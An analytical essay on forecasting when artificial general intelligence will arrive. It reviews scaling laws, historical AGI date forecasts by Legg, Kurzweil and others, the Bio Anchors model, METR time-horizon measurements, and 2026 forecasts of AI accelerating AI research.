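A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but working out what the model can do takes a further step. The most interesting errors may barely affect this average. Gwern gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always predicting the right pronoun reduces the total loss by at most one bit compared with guessing between "he" and "she". That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

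Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about a fifth of the training text. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, more than seven percentage points higher. Gwern's essay states that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it appears to give one figure in bits and the other in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73. That was enough for GPT-3 to start learning new tasks from examples in its prompt.

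Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly because a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Forecasters who track only finished tasks will see almost no progress before the jump, but they can anticipate it by measuring success on each step.

Marin forecasts benchmark scores with a second set of measurements, which relate the results of many existing models to each other. This works for existing tests that weaker models can partly pass, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test. In 2020 Gwern asked whether anyone knew what abilities a further 30% fall in the loss would bring, and answered, "Not that I know of." Someone who extended Kaplan's curve that year could have predicted a much larger model's loss, but not the point at which such a model would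 write working software or prove new theorems.

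## How the forecast dates turned out

People who published dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 1985 and 2011 relied on hardware trends, plans for their own projects, or a general feeling about the field. None of them had a scaling law for language models. Some of their dates are still in the future, and some that have passed are open to argument because people disagree about what counts as AGI.

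### Dates from 1985 to 2011

| Forecaster | Year | Method | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Solomonoff | 1985 | a sequence of six milestones | one estimate per milestone, the last for machines far more capable than all computer scientists together | machines can read English and solve research problems, but the last milestone is still ahead |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | hardware trends | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | open |
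| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | the brain's computing power | superintelligence by about 2033 | open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999, 2005 | exponential growth in computing | a machine passes the Turing test by 2029; "singularity" in 2045 | passed in a five-minute version; stricter version open |
| Poll at the AI@50 conference | 2006 | opinion | all aspects of human intelligence: 41% said over fifty years, 41% never | open |
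| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | his own design, with enough effort and money | about ten years | missed, but the money never came |
| Henry Markram | 2009 | simulating the brain's cells | an artificial human brain within ten years | missed |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | hardware trends, machine learning and neuroscience | AGI most likely in 2025, on average 2028 | no agreed AGI in 2025; 2028 open |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | the same | a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | at least two years late |

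Solomonoff thought the later milestones would follow each other quickly, because machines that could do computer science would speed up the field. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but gave no probability.

Bostrom, a philosopher, took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second as the least a human-level mind would need and 10¹⁷ as the most. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. They reached them in 2005 and 2018. He argued that superintelligence could arrive in the first third of the century, but in a postscript he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, so quoting 2033 as the date he expected overstates his confidence. Moravec's date of about 2028 and Schmidhuber's of about 2040 came from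 similar long-run trends.

Many researchers expected AGI to take centuries, but few published a calculation. Robin Hanson did in 2012. He had been asking AI researchers how far their specialities had advanced towards human ability in the past twenty years, and a typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 years (20 / 0.10) to 400 years (20 / 0.05). The constant pace was the weak assumption, since deep learning took off that same year, and within about a decade machines matched people on many standard tests of vision, speech and translation.

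### Legg's forecast of 2025 or 2028

Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, was working the year before at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The mean of his probability distribution was 2028, because he thought AGI might well take until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036, and he predicted that when it did, sceptics would deny it.

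His first reason was the growth in computer speed. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the line to 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first machine to reach 10¹⁸ on the standard test did so in 2022. The second target looks unlikely to be met on that test, which uses very precise 64-bit numbers. But on the 16-bit numbers that neural networks use, the 100,000 GPUs that Elon Musk's company xAI installed in 2024 could perform about 10²⁰ operations a second.

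Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was wrong, since even the fastest computers of the time would have taken years to train GPT-3.

Legg expected the algorithms to come from neuroscience and machine learning. Neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from rewards by a method resembling temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects its estimate of future reward as it gets new information. Leading researchers told Legg that they would understand this system within ten years. The cortex was harder to understand, and he doubted that research on it would help AI much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years, in the form of powerful models that learn to generate sequences.

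The second guess has held up well. GPT-3, released in 2020, was such a model. But it was a transformer, and the methods Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, have mostly fallen out of use. His hopes for the brain's reward system have held up less well. Developers train models with rewards, but they took the methods from machine learning, and the method in DeepSeek's reasoning experiment doesn't use temporal-difference learning.

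In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow range when other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his choice of whom to ask might have biased this. In a 2011 interview, he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His earlier range had implied at least a 90% chance by 2036, so Shulman's objection seems to have been sound.

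### The Halloween scenario and the proto-AGI

Legg had described what he expected in more detail at a talk in London on Halloween 2009. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, lists his three assumptions about that period:

- Desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks.
- Neuroscientists would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well.

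Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. Nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such an AGI safe.

The last part of Legg's forecast describes the early 2020s well if "brain-like" is replaced with "transformer-based". The desktop computers came later than he assumed. In 2025 a $999 graphics card could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only on 4-bit numbers. His example of a general method that already worked was the small version of AIXI, whose developers were teaching it draughts and planned to move on to chess.

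At the end of 2011 Legg kept his main forecast and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. In 2019 separate trained programs could do most of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. It was a single transformer that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could not process sound, so even then the forecast had only partly come true.

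Legg has hardly moved his main date since. In a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he still gave a 50 percent chance by 2028, but for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. To count as minimal AGI, a system must pass a large set of typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. By that standard, AGI did not arrive in the year he had considered most likely. In September 2026 Google DeepMind said that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

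### What a good date is worth

In 2011 Legg described his AGI forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell shape with a longer tail on the late side. With the mode and mean he gave in 2009, such a curve puts about 30% of the probability between 2025 and 2029. Spreading the probability evenly over the fifty years from 2009 would put 10% there, and spreading it over three centuries would put less than 2%. If people eventually agree that AGI arrived in those five years, Legg's forecast will have given that outcome about three times the probability that the fifty-year forecast did, and almost twenty times the probability that the three-century forecast did.

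Even if Shane Legg's 2025 date proved accurate, trusting his next forecast would also require that he had good reasons for this one. The neuroscience he cited in 2009 can't have been the source of the date, because he wrote that he had already been predicting 2025 for ten years. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him, in about 2001, that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He inferred that algorithms able to use more of both would become increasingly valuable.

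This argument was good and it came before the evidence, so he deserves substantial credit for it. It gives a stronger reason to expect learning to improve a great deal by the 2020s than to expect it to reach human level in 2025 or 2028. He deserves little credit for the neuroscience, and the rest of his success with the date may be luck.

### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil is easier to check than Legg because his 1999 book contains many predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, according to a companion post. Each worked through the statements in a different random order. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on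 the rest. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

Kurzweil gave himself much higher marks. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%. Some of the difference comes from how each side divided the text. If four statements depend on one mistaken assumption, an auditor may count four errors and the author only one. The statements also vary in difficulty. Kurzweil made a bold and incorrect prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, but he also predicted correctly that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was easy to foresee.

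Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. In a second audit in 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated about 24% true or weakly true and about 65% false or weakly false. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements about virtual reality and lifelike three-dimensional phone calls. One of the most accurate predictions was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy. He also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms to take up most of the world's computing by 2019. That was too early, and genetic algorithms never became important, but few people in 1999 expected neural networks to have such a large role.

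These results are respectable for such specific long-range predictions, but they are poor support for his confidence in his own accuracy. They are also little help in judging his date for human-level AI, since someone who predicts encryption correctly may still be wrong about minds.

### Studies of past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

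Experts' forecast dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 55 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala could check against the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the end of that expected life, contradicting the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always twenty years away, because 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The pattern was almost the same for non-experts and for 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

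That conclusion rested on a mistake, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained. The column that the study used to identify experts apparently recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Schmidhuber and others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the forecasts again by the forecaster's field. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results:

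| Forecaster's field | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Anything else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working directly on AGI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they expected it to succeed soon. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and some of the groups are very small.

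Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He read several histories of AI, traced famous forecasts to their original sources, and asked whether he would have believed them at the time. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks.

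He also found that later writers had exaggerated the early optimism. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what researchers expected. About 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The largest group, which is rarely quoted, therefore made a reasonable forecast that it would arrive after 2022.

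In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh followed up with *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which presented case studies of five predictions, including Kurzweil's. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided expert judgement.

### A hundred forecasters

Some forecast dates would be close to right even if every forecaster were guessing. Suppose that in 2000, 100 people each named a year between 2001 and 2050, with two people choosing each year. If AGI arrives in 2027, the ten who named 2025 to 2029 will seem to have predicted it, but a different ten would seem to have done so if it arrived in 2043.

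Suppose five of the 100 had real insight, which gave them a 40% chance of naming a year in the right five-year window, while the other 95 were guessing and had a 10% chance. On average, two of the insightful people and nine or ten of the guessers would be right. Only about one in six of those who were right would have had real insight, so a correct date alone would be a poor reason to trust someone's next forecast.

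Real forecasts are not spread evenly, which makes this worse. Someone who always says that AI is 16 to 25 years away would have predicted 1981–1990 in 1965, 2001–2010 in 1985 and 2021–2030 in 2005. If AGI arrives before 2030, the forecasters of 2005 will look much wiser than their predecessors despite having the same habit. This is a reason to give more credit to someone who keeps the same date as it approaches. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had moved to about 1994. Legg has kept his date of 2028 since 2009, although his current target, "minimal AGI", may be easier than the one he started with.

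The surviving records are also a biased sample. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, 23 from one series of interviews in 2011–12, and only 19 from anyone else. The interviews and much of the search involved people connected with MIRI or its website LessWrong, so a search among ordinary machine-learning researchers might have found different forecasts. Only three of the forecasts dated from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three compared computers with the brain. The collection omitted Solomonoff's 1985 estimates.

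### Projects that also had a general method

Looking only at the forecasters whose methods worked would hide how many others had a general method and a plan. Cyc and Numenta were two long-lived examples, and there were several more:

| Project | Years | General method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | logical inference on parallel computers | working machines that found little use |
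| CAM-Brain, Hugo de Garis | 1993–2001 | evolving neural networks in special hardware | aimed at a billion neurons by 2001, but ended when its sponsor went bankrupt |
| Cog, MIT | 1993–2003 | a humanoid robot that would learn through its body and from people | simple reaching and social responses |
| Webmind, Ben Goertzel | 1997–2001 | many interacting programs with shared knowledge | the company ran out of money |

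The Fifth Generation was the most influential of these. Japan announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American companies responded by forming MCC, the consortium where Lenat started Cyc.

Some of these failures are stronger evidence against the methods than others. Webmind closed before anyone could test its design on a large scale, while Cyc had about 40 years to succeed. Neural networks would also have looked disappointing in 2000, and giving up on them would have seemed sensible. Still, an investor in 1990 who correctly believed that some general method would work, and backed one of those available, would probably have lost the money.

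### Dates without a definition

Some forecasts can't be shown to have failed because nobody can say what would count as failure. In 1977 John McCarthy was already giving his range of five to 500 years, which then covered 1982 to 2477. Goertzel's ten-year forecast depended on people really trying, so he could always answer that they had not. Armstrong and Sotala complain that readers have to study Schmidhuber's paper carefully to work out what an "Omega point" is and what would not qualify.

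The problem persists in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which Lee (2026) examines in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). One of the report's new forecasts is "AGI 2027", with no definition, although the report is unusually careful about its record. It marked two of its ten forecasts from the previous year right, five partly right and three wrong, and required every condition in a forecast to be met. Lee contrasts the undefined forecast with that of a panel of forecasters who define AGI as outperforming a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost.

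Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, use different standards for AGI. Hassabis wants to judge it by an "Einstein Test", according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), while Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can. A machine could meet one standard years before the other, so the two founders could claim different dates for AGI.

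Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is harder to reinterpret because he bet on it under agreed rules. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Three judges will each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its average ranking for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

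## What the record implies for forecasts made now

Most forecasts published in 2026 can't be checked yet, though Kurzweil and Kapor will know by the end of 2029 who has won their bet. The reasoning behind current forecasts is easier to judge, because earlier forecasters used the same methods and we can compare their predictions with what happened. Forecasters still extend trends in computing power, guess how much of it a mind needs, and infer abilities from test scores.

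### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long report that became known as Bio Anchors. Moravec had asked when a computer would match a working brain. Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a model with human abilities:

1. Guess how many operations the training would take. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One counted all the computation in the brains of our animal ancestors. Others started from the computing power of one human brain and varied the length of the tasks a model would have to learn, from seconds to years. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
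2. Estimate how fast effective compute grows. This is the number of operations a developer can afford, multiplied by the gain from better methods.
3. Find the year in which the supply catches up with the requirement.

Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this was about twenty years too late, and most of the error came from one input.

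| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Better methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two assumed figures.) Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she based her figure for better methods mainly on one study. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the network that won the 2012 contest. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than the 2012 winner, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but couldn't work directly on the training cost of a machine that didn't exist. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on tasks like this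 one, which networks had already mastered. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose general intelligence needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, about the distance Astral Codex Ten has in mind. With constant growth:

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 3.6-fold growth a year, this would take 21.6 years, until about 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take 11.7 years, until about 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because growth in her model slowed over time.

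John Crox did a fuller version of this correction in 2025, using a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built that successor for Open Philanthropy in 2023, adding the effect of AI that helps with AI research. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. Crox's changes moved the model's date from 2043 to 2030. Faster growth alone moved it to about 2034, and most of the remaining shift came from Crox's rough estimate of how much AI research the models of 2024 could already automate.

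Critics identified the model's weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two vague guesses, such as one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed numbers. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

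People don't agree that general intelligence has arrived, so calling the report twenty years late still means comparing its forecast with other forecasts. Researchers have very uncertain measurements of the growth rates and none of the requirement. If methods improve ten-fold a year, Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the simple calculation gives 2028. If the requirement is also a thousand times larger, the calculation gives about 2030. The correction makes 2030 a reasonable result, but it doesn't show that the model is right.

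### The length of task an AI can finish

Many newer forecasts start from test results instead of the brain. The best-known results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers first record how long human experts take to finish various tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. The standard curve is:

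chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours and at 80% of those that take about seven. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them.

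The doubling time has been getting shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Extending the historical trend from the March 2025 horizon of about an hour gives seven or eight hours by November 2026, while the faster 2025 trend gives about 23. If the latest trend holds for another year, 27 hours will become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

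In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. She withdrew this forecast in March because a new model had reached about 12 hours, and guessed over 100 hours instead (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure is much closer to her first forecast, although the set of tasks has changed and she was unsure whether anyone could still measure the horizon by then.

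Such measurements are more reliable for the rate of change than for the level at any one time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that he could not test and that could change the doubling time itself.

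Equal steps on the graph aren't equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are ten-fold increases. Very long tasks may be easier than their length suggests, because people can usually divide a month's work into smaller jobs. Cotra compares them to a school test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each.

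### From test tasks to real work

A longer horizon on METR's tasks matters to a forecast of general intelligence only if the ability carries over to other work. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated since the first reasoning models in 2024. But its data mostly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can reward a model for correct answers, and the speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

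METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models lag on this kind of work but are still getting better at it.

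*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 18 months. Naam's more serious point is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and dates based on the benchmark trend could be many years too early. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it will continue, but the growth of internal horizons is the right thing to measure.

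### A forecast based on AI speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI progress up to the point in 2027 when machines take over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

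Their dates then moved sharply because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

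Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
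|---|---|
| extend recent growth in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| extend the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| extend the speed-up per point on a general ability index | July or December 2027 |
| a simple feedback model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| their own full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

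The update's forecasters all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4% in the full model. Discarding the runs that don't match the new figure makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The starting figure is also uncertain. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to anything from 1.2-fold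 to 2.4-fold.

AI can also speed up research without setting off runaway progress. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within five years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), so something else would have to limit progress. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, only three fit within five years. A single measurement of a 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with either case.

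Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the report strongly persuaded him that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately persuaded him that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress will keep accelerating only if the extra research labour from more capable AI produces more useful research, and that research produces more capable AI. Anthropic's speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't so far stopped extra labour from producing more useful research. Davidson thinks it still could, particularly if many discoveries appear only in larger training runs.

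The historical record is little help in judging forecasts made now. Lenat's Eurisko stalled and Engelbart's tools never made toolmaking radically faster, but this shows only that a feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself. Neither could do anything like the work that coding agents do now.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Short-range forecasts have recently underestimated AI progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a year and a half of such forecasts, including his own.

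| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes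 proof came in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time and would have worked well if the new trend hadn't lasted, so the miss doesn't show that forecasters should always expect the fastest recent trend to continue. His $225 billion forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

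Surveys look even less reliable for predicting a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain by the extra time it can take to deploy an invention across the economy. Sarma and colleagues also note that wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

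### Slow institutions and methods that may stall

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. The paper develops a position from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

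So far, AI has had no large effect on total output or employment, as they expected. But Todd and most other forecasters predicted this too, so it doesn't favour either side. The economy would provide a real test if AI could do most office work and output still hardly changed. Their claim is mostly about AI's effects, and a machine could have general intelligence for years before hospitals and law firms reorganised around it.

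They also make a claim about ability, which bears more directly on the dates. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and doubt that tests with checkable answers can show how close AI is to automating research. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion. If choosing a good research question is the hard part, the AI Futures dates are too early. The counterargument is that much AI research does have checkable results, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss.

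Other researchers expect the present method to stall. Sutton and Byrnes both think something better will have to replace language models, and Astral Codex Ten associates this kind of view with the most distant dates still being forecast. The best evidence for it is that models still learn poorly after deployment and need far more text than a person does. Such predictions have often been wrong about neural networks, which have passed many supposed limits since 1969, but they have a good record for AI methods in general. Expert systems, counts of word sequences and Cyc all improved for years before they stalled.

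Progress could also slow because money runs short, even if the method hasn't reached a limit. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, it will increase about 600-fold in five years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, better chips will supply a factor of ten, and developers would have to get the remaining factor of 60 by spending more or training for longer. A training run that costs $500 million now would then cost $30 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute to slow for this sort of reason, before allowing for any help from AI researchers.

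### Which steps have worked before

A forecast for 2027 or 2030 usually combines several of these steps, and their records are very uneven.

| Step | Record | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| extending growth in computing power | good | Moravec's and Legg's hardware dates were within a few years |
| extending a model's loss to larger scale | good, over limited ranges | Marin's forecast was within 0.2% |
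| estimating the gain from better methods | mixed | Cotra assumed 1.3-fold a year, against a later figure of 3.0 |
| inferring the compute needed from a brain | mixed | it suggested roughly when AI would take off, but badly underestimated training |
| extending test scores and task lengths | mixed | the direction was right and the pace usually too slow |
| converting test results into real work | mixed | coding agents became useful, but OpenAI's internal horizon lags far behind |
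| predicting that AI research will keep accelerating itself | none | one uncertain estimate of an early speed-up |

This supports a long-range forecast such as the corrected Bio Anchors model more than it supports the AI Futures dates for 2027, though the long-range forecast is less precise. Decades of data support its main input, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the simple calculation by only about a year. The AI Futures dates depend much more on the last two rows. Those dates could still be right, since something with no past record can still happen, and measurements from inside a leading company are more relevant than anything Moravec had. But Moravec's success in forecasting hardware is no reason to trust a forecast of self-accelerating research.

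### One history

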